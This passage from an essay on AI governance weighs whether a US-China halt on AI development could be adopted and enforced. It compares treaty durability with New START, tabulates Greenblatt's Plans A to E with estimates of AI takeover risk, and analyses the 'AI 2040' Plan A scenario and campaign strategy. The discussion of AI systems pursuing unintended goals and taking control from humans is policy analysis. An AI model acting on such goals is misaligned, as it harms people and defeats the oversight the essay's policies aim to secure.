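START I held for its full 15 years, although the Soviet Union broke up before the treaty took effect. For 14 months after it expired, a 2002 treaty still limited American and Russian warheads but had no inspections of its own. The encyclopedia article *New START* also lists two failed attempts: START II, which never took effect, and START III, which the negotiators never finished.

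New START also formally lasted 15 years, but inspectors worked for only about the first nine. In September 2025, Russia offered to observe the main limits for another year without verification. Donald Trump said this sounded like a good idea, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, but apparently never replied. Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* that the expiry left the United States and Russia without any legally binding limit on deploying strategic weapons.

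The Iran deal broke down much sooner, despite its thorough inspections, after a new American president inherited it from a rival who supported it. The United States left in 2018 and restored its sanctions, and Iran then expanded its nuclear program, as Business Recorder's *Premature end to Iran nuclear deal after reimposed UN sanctions* recounts.

The three agreements ran for a combined total of about 29 years before they expired or a main party suspended or left them. Two suspensions or withdrawals in 29 years is about 7 percent a year. If a halt faced the same risk every year, its chance of surviving for *n* years would be 0.93ⁿ, or about 86 percent for two years and 11 percent for thirty. Three agreements are far too few for a reliable estimate, and a different choice of agreements would give a more hopeful one. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has been in force since 1970, and only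 North Korea has announced its withdrawal. But the arithmetic shows why a long halt is a different political task from a short one. For an agreement to have an 80 percent chance of lasting, the annual risk can be almost 11 percent if the term is two years, but only about 0.7 percent if it is thirty.

One president could support a two-year halt throughout. A thirty-year halt would have to survive seven or eight American presidential elections, as well as changes of leadership in China. Many of the later leaders would have had no part in the agreement and might not remember the event that prompted it.

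If methods and chips kept improving during an AI halt, states would also be more tempted to leave as time passed, and enforcement would become harder. A state that left after ten years could train much stronger models almost at once. The nuclear treaties mostly didn't have this problem. New START limited weapons that both countries already knew how to build, so its expiry didn't suddenly give either of them a new kind. An AI halt might still be justified because it would give safety researchers ten years to work, but its collapse could be more dangerous than the end of an arms treaty.

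Drafters can reduce one part of the risk by leaving out an expiry date. New START allowed only one extension, of up to five years, so keeping it in force after that would have required a new agreement. A treaty without an end date continues unless a party decides to leave. However, governments may be less willing to sign a treaty they can't allow to lapse.

### The policy that governments actually adopt

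Politics can also change what a policy contains. In March 2020, the economist Robin Hanson argued for letting small groups of volunteers catch COVID-19 deliberately and isolate until they recovered. His colleague Tyler Cowen used the phrase "Hansonian Netherlands" for an article about the weak Dutch lockdown. Hanson objected that he had proposed controlled infection with isolation and had never wanted the virus to spread unchecked. Cowen answered that "it all gets filtered through public choice", meaning the process by which voters, politicians and officials turn proposals into policy. He thought only blunt messages would survive this process, so in practice Hanson's idea would become something like the Dutch approach.

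For AI policy, Cowen's point is that researchers may assess one version of a halt while governments adopt another. Legislators might exempt military data centers, raise the compute limit to spare companies that already exceed it, or drop the restrictions on research. Any of these changes could win votes, but exempting military data centers would give a state somewhere to hide forbidden training, and dropping the research restrictions would let the limit weaken at the rates above.

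Suppose, with invented numbers, that a halt has an 80 percent chance of working as its designers wrote it, but that a weakened version has only a 20 percent chance. If there is a 70 percent chance that any halt governments adopt will be the weakened version, the chance that an adopted halt works is:

0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38

A study of the original design would report a figure twice as high. Even if every technical detail were correct, that figure would be wrong because the study assessed the wrong policy.

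Cowen's claim is too strong as a general rule. During the pandemic, many governments learned to treat outdoor gatherings differently from indoor ones. New START's negotiators agreed on how much adhesive tape an inspector could carry. They also compromised on spare missiles, which the treaty monitored but did not limit in number, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. Specialists had time to work out such details, and few voters cared about them. A halt that legislators passed in a panic would probably be blunter. That may be a reason to prefer Krueger's simple rule, under which everyone stops, to a licensing system with many exceptions, though even a simple rule can acquire exemptions.

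Because of these connections, it is a mistake to estimate the chances of adoption and successful enforcement separately and then multiply them. The enforcement estimate has to be for the version governments would adopt, at the time they would adopt it, with the cooperation they could expect from rivals. For example, an estimate of whether governments could enforce a strict halt today is of little use in judging whether they could enforce a weaker one in 2030.

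The distinction remains useful because the two problems need different remedies. In 2023, Russian and American inspectors knew how to do their jobs but Putin would not let them, so better equipment would not have helped. If a dangerous model is already on thousands of private computers, even a treaty that Washington and Beijing both intend to honor will not remove it.

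## How can proposals be compared when political will is uncertain?

Nobody knows whether the American and Chinese governments will want to limit AI two years from now, but people who work on AI policy have to choose today which proposals to develop. They can prepare a separate plan for each level of political will, or they can assume that governments want a particular policy and work out what would happen. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, has worked on a prominent example of each method.

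### A plan for each level of will

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) considers how to stop AI systems from pursuing goals their developers did not intend. He describes five situations, each with less political will than the one before. Under Plan A, strong international cooperation gives researchers about ten years to make AI safe. Under Plan B, the US government secures one to three years. Plan C relies on the leading AI company to spend its lead over rivals, perhaps two to nine months, on safety. Under Plan D, only a small team inside the company works seriously on the problem. Under Plan E, almost nobody does, so the main task is to build political will.

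Greenblatt estimated how likely each situation was and how likely AI systems would be to take control from humans in it. Charbel Raphael, a critic of the plans, puts these estimates in a table and multiplies the two for each situation to show how much it adds to the total risk.

| Plan | What safety work gets | Chance of the situation | Takeover risk in it | Added to total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
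| A | About 10 years | 5% | 7% | 0.35 points |
| B | 1–3 years | 10% | 13% | 1.30 points |
| C | 2–9 months | 25% | 20% | 5.00 points |
| D | A small team with limited computing power | 45% | 45% | 20.25 points |
| E | Almost nothing | 15% | 75% | 11.25 points |

The last column adds up to about 38 percent. Plan D accounts for more than half of that, while Plans A and B together account for less than 2 points, largely because Greenblatt thought governments were unlikely to do so much. He therefore recommended working mainly on Plans C and D, in which the staff and leaders of AI companies matter most.

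If researchers cut the risk under Plan D by a tenth, from 45 to 40.5 percent, total risk would fall by 0.45 × 4.5, or about 2 points. The same proportional improvement under Plan A would lower it by only 0.05 × 0.7, or 0.035 points. But if someone doubled the chance of Plan A from 5 to 10 percent, at the expense of Plan D, total risk would fall by 0.05 × (45 − 7), or 1.9 points. Greenblatt's advice is therefore right if making Plan D a tenth safer is easier than doubling the chance of an international agreement. The table doesn't show how hard either would be.

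Marsh, in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, draws a different conclusion from nearly the same plans. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most mental tasks.) Marsh agrees that Plan A is the best and the least likely, and that C or D is the most likely. But his first priority is to make Plan A more likely, and his second is to improve how people would carry out the other plans.

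Marsh favors preparations that would do little harm under any of the plans, such as a register of AI chips and equipment that would restrict a data center to running approved models. A few thousand trained installers and auditors could fit the equipment if the United States and China made a deal. It would make a deal easier to enforce and might make it easier to adopt. AI companies would fight hard against unplugging their chips, but they would lose less if they could keep earning money from existing models. These preparations don't require anyone to predict political will accurately, because fairly little would be lost if it never appeared.

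Other policies help under one plan and may hurt under another. A stronger US position in the AI race will leave the country better off if talks fail, and may make China more eager to negotiate, but Washington may then see less need for a deal. For this reason, Marsh is unsure whether export controls are good or bad, and he reports that opinions also vary within the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that published his essay.

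Charbel Raphael's main objection to Plan B is that it neglects China. The US government can't spend one to three years on safety if a Chinese company would catch up in that time. Greenblatt replied briefly that the United States might sabotage Chinese AI companies. Charbel Raphael then asked the AI model Claude to reconsider the 13 percent risk and got an estimate of about 27 percent, with a range from 15 to 45. That would add only 1.4 points to the total. The objection matters more if it also applies to Plans C and D, as he thinks it does, because a company's lead over its American rivals is of little use if a Chinese rival is just behind.

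The plans also differ in whose will they depend on. Plan A needs at least two governments, Plan B needs one, and Plan C may need only a few executives. A rise in American concern could therefore lead to Plan B without making Plan A more likely. Marsh considers a race led by the US government "pretty terrible" compared with a deal, because it could provoke a war and would make it easier for leaders to amass power. Greenblatt's table covers only the risk of an AI takeover, so it leaves these dangers out.

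### Assuming that governments want a deal

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 and written by Greenblatt and five others, takes the other approach. It tells the story of a US–Chinese agreement, also called Plan A, year by year until 2040. The group calls the plan "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction". Its members do not expect governments to adopt it, but they try to predict what would happen if governments did.

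In the story, AI dominates the 2028 US presidential election, and the two countries make their deal in 2029. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the text, explains the terms in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The governments jointly control the supply of new AI chips and tell each other where existing ones are. They move nearly all of these existing chips to licensed data centers, where each country's auditors can inspect the other's work. Alexander says the monitoring equipment would take one or two years to get ready.

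Under the deal, companies continue to train models below a ceiling on their abilities, which the two countries raise together. Companies also have to publish their research, so outsiders can examine it and dozens of other companies can catch up. In the mid-2030s, development pauses once systems are about as capable as the best human experts. Researchers then use those systems to work out how to make superintelligence safe, and build it in 2040. Without the deal, it would have arrived in 2030.

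Alexander says the project made America wise "by narrative fiat", while its rivals "still have to behave in believable ways". In the scenario, China agrees partly because it too fears losing control of AI, and partly because it is behind in the race and would prefer an enforced tie, but it cheats when it has reason to.

| Part of the story | Status |
|---|---|
| The US government proposes the deal and makes good decisions afterward | Assumed |
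| China accepts the deal and may try to cheat | Meant to be realistic |
| Auditors find nearly all chips | An estimate |
| AI progress and economic growth under the deal | Forecasts |

Climate researchers do something similar when they assume that every government acts as ambitiously as its institutions allow. The result can help show whether a policy would work, but not how likely governments are to adopt it.

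Besides the earlier estimate that inspectors would find 98.5 percent of existing chips, one of the authors gives three more in a reply to a reader of Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. A secret project would have about a thirtieth of the computing power that the leading companies had before the deal. It would have about a 10 percent chance of building AI better than top human experts before 2040. The deal would have about a 50 percent chance of collapsing or becoming much weaker by then.

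The authors worry more about governments giving up the deal than about inspectors missing a secret project. The two dangers overlap, because the discovery of a secret project could itself end the deal. A 50 percent chance of failure over the 11 years from 2029 to 2040 is about 6 percent a year, close to the 7 percent for the three nuclear agreements discussed earlier. Even if both governments sign, the scenario in which the deal lasts until 2040 is therefore only about as likely as one in which it fails.

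The deal's expected life also explains why development continues. According to Alexander, the biggest risk of going too slowly is that the agreement falls apart before researchers have finished. He also says a secret project using hidden chips could reach a dangerous level after somewhat more than a decade, which is another reason to hurry. Better chips and algorithms would eventually make cheating easier too.

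### Could the same will achieve more?

A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement asked why two governments with enough will for Plan A wouldn't instead dismantle the chip supply chain, as Krueger proposes. The reader estimated that if the deal failed, rebuilding the supply chain and training advanced models would take 10 to 20 years, and trusted governments more to control machines than to control research. The project treats dismantling the supply chain as a version of Plan S, for "shutdown", and one author replied that it was plausibly as good as Plan A or better.

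The author worried most that a secret project with 100,000 chips could take a decisive lead if everyone else had stopped. The reader thought that spies would probably discover such a project and that other countries would bomb it, though neither considered the matter settled.

Different policies need different amounts of political will, so a recommendation that assumes enough will for Plan A but only today's will for a shutdown would favor Plan A unfairly. The reader thought Plan A would also be politically difficult, because it begins with a temporary shutdown and investors would not know when or whether it would end. The reader guessed that the resulting stock market crash would be 30 to 50 percent as large as one caused by dismantling the supply chain, and that industry would protest loudly either way.

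Even governments with the political will to act may still lack the capacity. The same reader imagined an American regulator with 200 staff trying to decide whether an Indian company had published enough about a new training method, while people complained to it about biased models and harm to fish. By the time the regulator raised the matter with India, other companies had copied the method. The reader doubted that regulators could slow research by more than a factor of two. According to a podcast producer in the same discussion, Romeo Dean, another of the scenario's authors, has conceded that publishing research would not slow progress enough by itself and that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulators.

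The plan leaves many decisions about enforcement to later negotiations. In a reply to *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, a co-author of the plan writes that the team debated how much structure to impose and decided to let countries handle problems case by case. That may be realistic, but it makes the plan's chance of success harder to estimate, because so much depends on rules that nobody has written.

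### Which parts are the recommendation?

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who helped improve the plan before publication, criticized its approach in an essay, "Selective Optimism". As Mowshowitz summarizes it, Ngo thinks the scenario is an optimistic forecast in which readers can't easily tell the plan's goals from details included for realism. He would also have removed the dates, since people tend to argue about 2040 instead of the policy. He questioned the emphasis on a race with China and doubted that AI would spread through the economy as quickly as the scenario describes.

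Thomas Larsen, a co-author of Plan A, replied that a supplement called "Plan A Assumptions" separates the hopes from the forecasts. He defended the language of a race by saying that people in Washington think in those terms. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, a reply to another critic, regrets that Plan A did not separate description from recommendation better, but says the difficulty is inherent in the format. It still favors the format over ordinary policy papers, which it says often avoid making any real claims about the future.

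The best defense of Plan A's detailed story is that writing one exposes contradictions. Ideas for the plan often seemed good until its writers found that they conflicted with another part of it. Larsen (2026), in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, says that rival proposals are difficult to compare because nobody has publicly worked them out in comparable depth. He wants others to write competing scenarios.

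This is a good argument for using scenarios to test whether the parts of a policy fit together, but a weaker one for using them to judge whether governments will adopt it. Ngo's criticism matters most for the second use, because a reader who follows the characters step by step to an agreement may come to think the agreement more likely, even though the American half of it is an assumption.

#### Would China accept second place?

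Yishan and Prakash, two other critics Mowshowitz cites, argue that China would not accept a lasting American lead. Yishan thinks China might accept equality, but Prakash expects the United States to insist on staying ahead. If both are right, the two governments would not sign the same terms.

The authors reply to Krier that the current situation is terrible for China, and they expect its leaders to recognize this as AI improves and the United States stays ahead. The plan also lets Chinese companies catch up, so the objection applies better to a deal that froze the American lead. Friedman makes a stronger objection in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. He points out that China would gain access to research and time to approach the frontier, the concessions most likely to make Washington refuse. A deal that kept a decisive American lead would look to Beijing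 like containment. Friedman uses "political feasibility" to mean that the two governments could agree on terms.

His objection shows that the scenario assumes the American government is willing both to slow down and to give up its lead. Better inspections would ease the fear of cheating, but they would not resolve the question of who gets what.

In an invented example, China insists on at least 45 percent of the computing power that a deal permits, and the United States insists on at least 60 percent. No agreement is possible because these minimums total 105 percent. If fear of AI leads each country to accept 10 points less, the minimums total 85 percent, which leaves room to bargain. Mowshowitz expects that a deal would be difficult but notes that past agreements often looked impossible until something pushed the parties to make them. So we can't infer from today's refusals whether the two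 countries would agree in a crisis.

#### The date of the deal

The scenario also assumes that political will arrives in time for a deal in 2029. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project wrote that AI companies would probably build smarter-than-human systems within 1 to 10 years, a range that begins before the deal. If AI able to replace the best human AI researchers arrived in 2027, it would come about two years before the deal.

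If AI arrives earlier than the story assumes, a deal two years later might be too late to prevent what it is meant to prevent. The date of the US presidential election is fixed, so if a deal needs an election fought over AI to create support for it, the plan would not work on that schedule. The authors said they wanted governments to adopt something like Plan A soon, because they were unsure how much time remained. Their policy could still work if adopted earlier, but they would need a different explanation of why governments would agree to it.

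### A worked comparison

Proposals for the United States and China vary widely in ambition. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) recommends "AI safety in parallel," which it describes as modest and pragmatic but vital. Plan A would put nearly every AI chip in both countries under joint inspection. A modest policy is easier to adopt but may remove much less risk, so we need a way to weigh ease of adoption against risk reduction.

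A simple formula keeps them apart:

value = chance of adoption × chance of success if adopted × share of risk removed if it succeeds

The chance of adoption measures political achievability, at least for getting the policy passed. The chance of success measures governmental feasibility if governments keep trying, but it also depends on how likely they are to give up. The last factor, how much good the policy does when it works, is separate from both.

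Suppose a strict limit on AI training has a 5 percent chance of adoption and, if adopted, an 80 percent chance of working. If it worked, it would remove half the risk. A modest rule has a 60 percent chance of adoption and, if adopted, a 50 percent chance of working, but it would remove only 5 percent of the risk if it worked. These numbers are invented and do not describe Sheehan's proposal or Plan A.

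| | Adoption | Success if adopted | Share of risk removed | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict limit | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.020 |
| Modest rule | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| Strict limit, twice as likely to pass | 0.10 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.040 |
| Strict limit, perfect enforcement | 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.025 |
| Strict limit, adopted late | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.0075 |

A value of 0.020 means that, on average, the policy removes 2 percent of the risk. The strict limit has a slightly higher value even though it will almost certainly not pass. Rejecting it because governments are unlikely to adopt it would ignore how much more risk it would remove if they did.

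Doubling the strict limit's chance of adoption from 5 to 10 percent adds 0.020 to its value, while making enforcement perfect adds only 0.005. Diplomats who double that chance would therefore achieve more than engineers who improve inspections from good to perfect, unless the better inspections also make governments more willing to sign.

The modest rule is different. Making its adoption certain would raise its value from 0.015 to 0.025, but making it work perfectly would raise it to 0.030. Its supporters might do better to hire inspectors than to win more votes. In general, an extra percentage point on a policy's chance of adoption is worth the following number of points on its chance of success:

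chance of success if adopted ÷ chance of adoption

That is 16 for the strict limit and about 0.8 for the modest rule. These figures don't settle where to spend money, because one kind of improvement may be much cheaper than the other.

The ranking of the two policies is also fragile. They would have equal value if the strict limit's chance of adoption were 3.75 percent instead of 5, and nobody can estimate the chance of a US–Chinese treaty that precisely. If the two countries adopted the strict limit only after hidden chips and better training methods had reduced its chance of success to 30 percent, its value would fall to 0.0075, half that of the modest rule. It would need a 10 percent chance of adoption to match the modest rule.

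### Why success depends on how adoption happens

The second factor has to be the chance that the policy will succeed if governments adopt it, which is 80 percent for a strict limit. The overall chance that the limit will be adopted and work is 0.05 × 0.8, or 4 percent. That figure already includes the 5 percent chance of adoption, so multiplying it by 5 percent again would count adoption twice and make the policy seem a twentieth as valuable as it is.

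The same mistake is possible with published estimates. In 2025, Greenblatt gave Plan A a 5 percent chance, and the AI Futures Project thinks its own Plan A would have about a 50 percent chance of failing by 2040. Multiplying these figures to get a 2.5 percent chance of a lasting deal could count the danger of collapse twice. Greenblatt's Plan A is a situation in which cooperation provides about ten years for safety work, so his 5 percent may already exclude deals that would collapse after two or three years.

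Governments might also adopt a policy in several ways that affect whether it works. Suppose the strict limit has a 2 percent chance of passing early, when it would have an 80 percent chance of success, and a 3 percent chance of passing late, after a disaster, when it would have a 30 percent chance. The total chance of adoption is still 5 percent, but the chance of success if adopted is:

(0.02 × 0.8 + 0.03 × 0.3) ÷ 0.05 = 0.5

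The strict limit is then worth 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0125, which is less than the modest rule's 0.015. An analyst who used the 80 percent figure from a study of early adoption would have ranked the policies wrongly, even though the study and the estimate of adoption were both correct.

Conditioning on adoption can also raise the estimate. Two governments that signed a strict limit would probably fear AI more than today's governments do, so they might try harder to enforce the limit. The reader who wanted to dismantle the supply chain made a similar argument, expecting that neither the United States nor China would want a secret project in such a world.

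Another participant in that discussion disagreed, arguing that each country could still gain power from AI slightly more advanced than its rival's, however dangerous both thought it was. In this participant's view, fear would lead them to agree on a lower limit, but honor and transparency would determine whether they kept to it. The first reader answered that countries sometimes keep commitments even when they would gain by cheating. An opinion poll measuring fear of AI wouldn't resolve this disagreement, because it is about whether countries would keep to the limit.

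### What the formula omits

The formula counts only benefits. A strict limit could delay medical treatments, give officials powers they might abuse, or make war more likely if one side accused the other of cheating. Many of these harms would occur even if the policy failed. If *h* is the harm a policy does once adopted, on the same scale as the risk it removes, then:

value = chance of adoption × (chance of success × share of risk removed − *h*)

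With *h* at 0.1, the strict limit is worth 0.05 × (0.4 − 0.1), or 0.015, the same as the modest rule if that rule does no harm. With *h* above 0.4, the strict limit does more harm than good. Someone who thinks superintelligence is far off will also estimate a much lower risk, so the same delay to medical research will seem more harmful by comparison. Mowshowitz accepts that people who don't expect superintelligence soon should oppose Plan A.

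The formula also treats adoption as all or nothing, but governments may adopt a weakened version of a policy, so an analyst has to estimate all three factors for each version and add up the results. A single figure for "a halt" will usually combine the popularity of a weak version with the benefits of a strong one.

Policies also affect each other. Suppose that passing the modest rule would raise the strict limit's chance of adoption by 2 percentage points, because officials would gain experience and build a register of chips. Since the modest rule has a 60 percent chance of passing, this adds:

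0.6 × 0.02 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.0048

That is almost a third of the modest rule's own value. If passing the rule instead reassured voters and lowered the strict limit's chance by 3 points, it would subtract 0.0072, nearly half of the rule's value. Whether this effect is positive or negative could matter more than a small error in any of the original estimates. We also cannot simply add the values of the two policies if governments adopt both, because a strict limit might already remove the risks that the modest rule addresses.

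## Should people argue for a policy they expect governments to reject?

A policy's chance of adoption depends partly on what people say about it. If everyone who wants a limit on AI training keeps quiet because they expect it to fail, politicians see no demand for it and it does fail. Someone who argues for the limit anyway may make it more likely to pass, but they may also waste their effort or discredit a smaller measure that could have passed.

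### How pessimism can come true

Threshold models, which the sociologist Mark Granovetter popularized in 1978, show how silence can spread. Suppose ten legislators all privately want a limit on AI training, but each will say so only after a certain number of colleagues have. The first needs none, the second needs one, the third needs two, and so on up to the tenth, who needs nine. If the first speaks, the others follow in turn until all ten have spoken, but if she stays silent, so do the other nine.

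Now suppose a newspaper column calls the limit hopeless and makes the fourth legislator slightly more cautious, so he waits for four colleagues to speak instead of three. The first three speak as before, but nobody else does, because the other seven each need at least four. An observer would count three supporters and conclude that the column was right, even though all ten still want the limit.

Expectations alone can decide the result when each person will act only if enough others do. Suppose ten legislators must decide at the same moment whether to speak for a policy, and each will speak only if at least five others do. They will all speak if they expect the others to, and none will if they expect silence. A campaigner who got five of them to commit publicly would bring in the other five, but one who got only four would bring in nobody else. A campaign can therefore look useless until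 just before it succeeds, which makes it hard to distinguish from one that never will.

The model also assumes that the legislators privately agree. If seven of the ten oppose a limit, the other three can't win by being braver. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and is married to its president, makes a similar objection about AI developers in a July 2025 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. He rejects the idea that everyone in AI would like to slow down and is only waiting for the others, because he thinks too many of them don't believe in the risks or don't care. Campaigners who lobby Congress think many legislators are privately afraid. Both claims could be true, since they are about different people. An anonymous survey of legislators would be better evidence of whether a cascade is possible than another poll of voters.

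### Did people give up on slowing AI too early?

In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (December 2022), Katja Grace complained that people who feared extinction from AI had mostly dismissed the idea of slowing it down. In her telling, they had spent about 15 years trying to design a perfectly good superintelligence, a wildly ambitious project, yet called it delusional to try to coordinate a large number of people. She wanted them to hold both projects to the same standard. She compared their "can't do attitude" to that of a friend who won't come to the beach because a package is arriving later, and who thinks of a new obstacle each time you remove one.

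Grace lists valuable technologies that people have held back over safety or ethical concerns. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Hardly anyone genetically modifies humans, though countries have not explicitly coordinated to avoid it. These cases are good evidence that people sometimes hold back a technology despite economic incentives to develop it. They are weaker evidence about a halt on frontier AI, because nobody was earning billions of dollars from modifying humans, as companies already do from AI.

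Grace says she has seen only part of a large community, so her essay can't show how common the dismissive attitude was. But one prediction she quotes has been partly tested. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, expected attempts to slow AI through regulation to fail because politicians, voters and businesses all like technological progress. Three months after her essay, thousands of people signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause. A comment on *Pausing AI might be good policy but it’s bad politics* reports a survey in which 51 percent supported a pause on AI research and 25 percent opposed it. Byrnes was therefore too pessimistic about voters, but no government adopted the pause, so he may still have been right about the outcome.

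### The researcher who wouldn't sign

In an online discussion of whether a global shutdown or a controlled takeoff was the better plan, a campaigner asked only that people who think a shutdown is next to impossible keep saying they would prefer one if it were feasible. Otherwise, the campaigner argued, the public can't tell them apart from people who oppose a shutdown because they want advanced AI soon.

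While handing out flyers for PauseAI, the campaigner met a former Machine Intelligence Research Institute researcher who was very worried about extinction. The researcher declined to sign a petition from PauseAI's American branch because a shutdown did not seem feasible. This confused the campaigner, who saw little connection between whether a shutdown was feasible and whether people should call for one.

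Whether declining to sign makes sense depends on what the researcher meant by "feasible." If the worry was that governments would refuse a shutdown, signing would put a little pressure on them, and declining means one fewer person speaking up. If the worry was that governments couldn't enforce a shutdown, declining makes more sense, because the campaign might succeed and the policy then fail. A participant in a different discussion feared that a weakly enforced pause would drive AI development into secret government programs and make a strong pause harder to get later. Another replied that bans on human cloning have probably reduced cloning, even though someone could still do it in secret.

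The campaigner also argued that an unnecessary shutdown would be the safer mistake because it leaves time to choose another plan, while settling for caution when a shutdown was necessary could be fatal. This argument is persuasive only to people who already think the danger is high and a shutdown would do little harm.

One skeptic in the discussion expected some governments to continue AI projects even after a treaty, and so worked on making AI safe without a shutdown. The skeptic still agreed, when asked, to keep saying publicly that everyone should stop. Doing this has almost no downside, and it lets people support a policy without predicting that governments will adopt it.

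A signature is also a vague signal. According to Astral Codex Ten, the 2023 letter was such a watered-down compromise that nobody really supported a six-month pause, and people signed to show support for one of the positions behind it. People can evidently sign a demand without expecting it to succeed or wanting exactly what it says, but the more their aims differ, the less a politician can learn from the number of signatures.

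### Having a plan ready

The economist Milton Friedman gave a different reason for developing proposals that governments currently reject. Economic Sociology's *Milton Friedman on the import of crises* (2023) quotes his preface to the 1982 edition of *Capitalism and Freedom*. He wrote there that only a crisis, real or perceived, produces real change, and that what governments do then depends on the ideas that are "lying around". He saw his job as keeping alternatives available until "the politically impossible becomes politically inevitable".

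Some people who want an AI treaty want to argue for it now so that politicians will remember it after a frightening demonstration of what AI can do. Germany's response to the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident is an encouraging example, because the country already had a strong environmental movement that could organize mass protests. But a protest group that stays small for many months may be unlikely to grow later, in which case starting early would achieve little.

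Focus groups in the summer of 2026 suggest that hearing about an incident can make people easier to persuade about AI risk. According to Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), participants in the first round dismissed warnings about future dangers as conjecture. After the full extent of an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, came to light, the researchers replaced quotations and references to well-known AI executives with a simple account of the incident. They found participants in the second round much easier to persuade. Most had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Focus groups are too small to measure an effect precisely, but the incident had done little to change these people's opinions until somebody explained it to them, which supports having people ready to explain the next one.

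Friedman's argument is a better reason to prepare a policy than to campaign for it. Lawyers can draft a treaty and engineers can test inspection equipment without a public campaign. A crisis won't leave time to train inspectors, so the most useful plans are ones that governments could carry out with their existing staff. People with other plans will also want the same politicians' attention.

### The case for asking for less

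In the 80,000 Hours interview, Karnofsky compares AI policy with campaigns for farm animals. Many activists used to protest with fake blood, hand out leaflets urging people to become vegan and aim for a legal ban on factory farming. Others began asking grocers and fast food companies to promise to buy only cage-free eggs. Ten protesters might be enough to get a promise, because it was cheap for the company. Companies have kept perhaps half of these promises, or somewhat more. Karnofsky used to run Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded such campaigns, and considers them its most successful program. He says people who work this way have to accept that they are trying to make the situation better rather than good.

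The analogy is weaker if the main danger from AI is a single catastrophe. Roughly half the hens benefit if half the companies keep their promises, but the least careful AI developer could cause a catastrophe even if all the others had improved. Karnofsky partly accepts this, since he sees no way to reach a low level of risk unless governments make everyone follow the same rules. He thinks modest measures also help bring about such rules, because they are prototypes whose faults people can find before a stricter system depends on them. This is close to Manheim's argument that national rules build capacity for a treaty.

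A group can also lose influence by asking for too much. Karnofsky recalls that AI safety advocates were briefly excited about requiring developers to have licenses. He believes that if Anthropic had endorsed the idea, the company would have lost a great deal of credibility and there would still be no licensing system. Byrnes similarly worried that AI researchers would come to see safety advocates as enemies and Luddites. Grace replied that many of those researchers were worried about AI themselves, and that the typical researcher in one survey put the chance of human extinction from AI at 5 to 10 percent.

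Karnofsky's family has a large financial stake in Anthropic, which could lose money under a strict limit, and he says listeners should take that into account. He still hopes that people campaigning for a strict international system succeed, and he thinks the fear they create pressures companies and governments to take smaller steps. But he expects a big change in political will to come more from new evidence, such as an incident or a scientific consensus about the risk, than from people repeating their arguments.

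Effort is limited, so people still have to choose between large and small demands. With the invented figures used earlier to compare a strict limit with a modest rule, raising the strict limit's chance of adoption by one percentage point is worth as much as raising the modest rule's by 16 points. That favors the ambitious campaign if it can make any difference. However, supporters of a modest bill can count votes and change their approach when it isn't working, while nobody can tell whether a year of campaigning has raised the chance of a treaty from 5 to 6 percent.

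### Do radical demands help or hurt moderate ones?

Political scientists and sociologists call the more extreme part of a movement its radical flank. A radical flank might make moderates look reasonable by comparison, or it might make the whole movement look unreasonable. Historical cases are hard to interpret because a group may turn radical as a result of the moderates' success.

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 people in total, one about animal rights and the other about climate change. Each participant read about two activist groups. One was moderate, and its description was the same for everyone. The researchers varied the other group's agenda and tactics separately. In the climate study, for example, that group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars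 and buildings over 15 years or to end all fossil fuel use within one year. Its members either held peaceful marches or damaged companies' property and threw stones at employees' cars.

The table gives average support for the second group. The two studies used different scales, and the agenda figures are simple averages of the published results for each condition.

| What varied in the first group | Animal rights study | Climate study |
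|---|---|---|
| Radical or moderate tactics | 5.25 or 5.01 | 73.15 or 69.31 |
| Radical or moderate agenda | 5.15 or 5.11 | 71.50 or 70.98 |

Radical tactics raised support for the moderate group by about 0.14 standard deviations in each study, a small effect. A radical agenda made no significant difference to that support, but it reduced support for the group that held it. In the animal rights study, support for that group fell from 4.46 to 2.53 when it wanted to end all human use of animals for food.

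The result about agendas is more relevant to AI, because people who want a halt mostly pursue a radical goal by lawful means. It gives little reason to think they help or harm a modest bill, but it suggests they may make themselves less popular. However, the setting was artificial in that participants read about the two groups one after the other, which Simpson and colleagues say probably made the moderates look better by contrast. In real politics, opponents also try to convince the public that moderates and radicals are the same people.

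Other experiments on tactics have had mixed results. *The Radical Flank* describes two. In one, with 485 people, about a British university's catering, a violent faction raised support for the moderates. In the other, with 455 people, about fracking in the United States, a violent faction lowered support for the radicals. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements* found in three experiments, on animal rights, Black Lives Matter and anti-Trump protests, that extreme tactics reduced support for the cause itself. Breaking the law for an AI halt would therefore be a gamble even for someone who cared only about the cause.

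*They're going too far*, an Austrian experiment with 1,407 adults, found that moderate climate activists gained public support by openly distancing themselves from radicals. If that also holds for AI, people working on a modest law have a reason to refuse when the campaigner asks them to say they would prefer a shutdown.

Moderate proposals can harm radical ones too. The essay *Radical Flank Effect and Reasonable Moderate Effect* warns that someone can push a sensible position out of the Overton window by inventing a milder one, which makes the original look extreme. The AI Policy Institute's poll is consistent with this, since far fewer voters chose a temporary ban when safety standards were the alternative. But those voters may simply have preferred standards, without being manipulated by the comparison.

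### Two mistakes about feasibility

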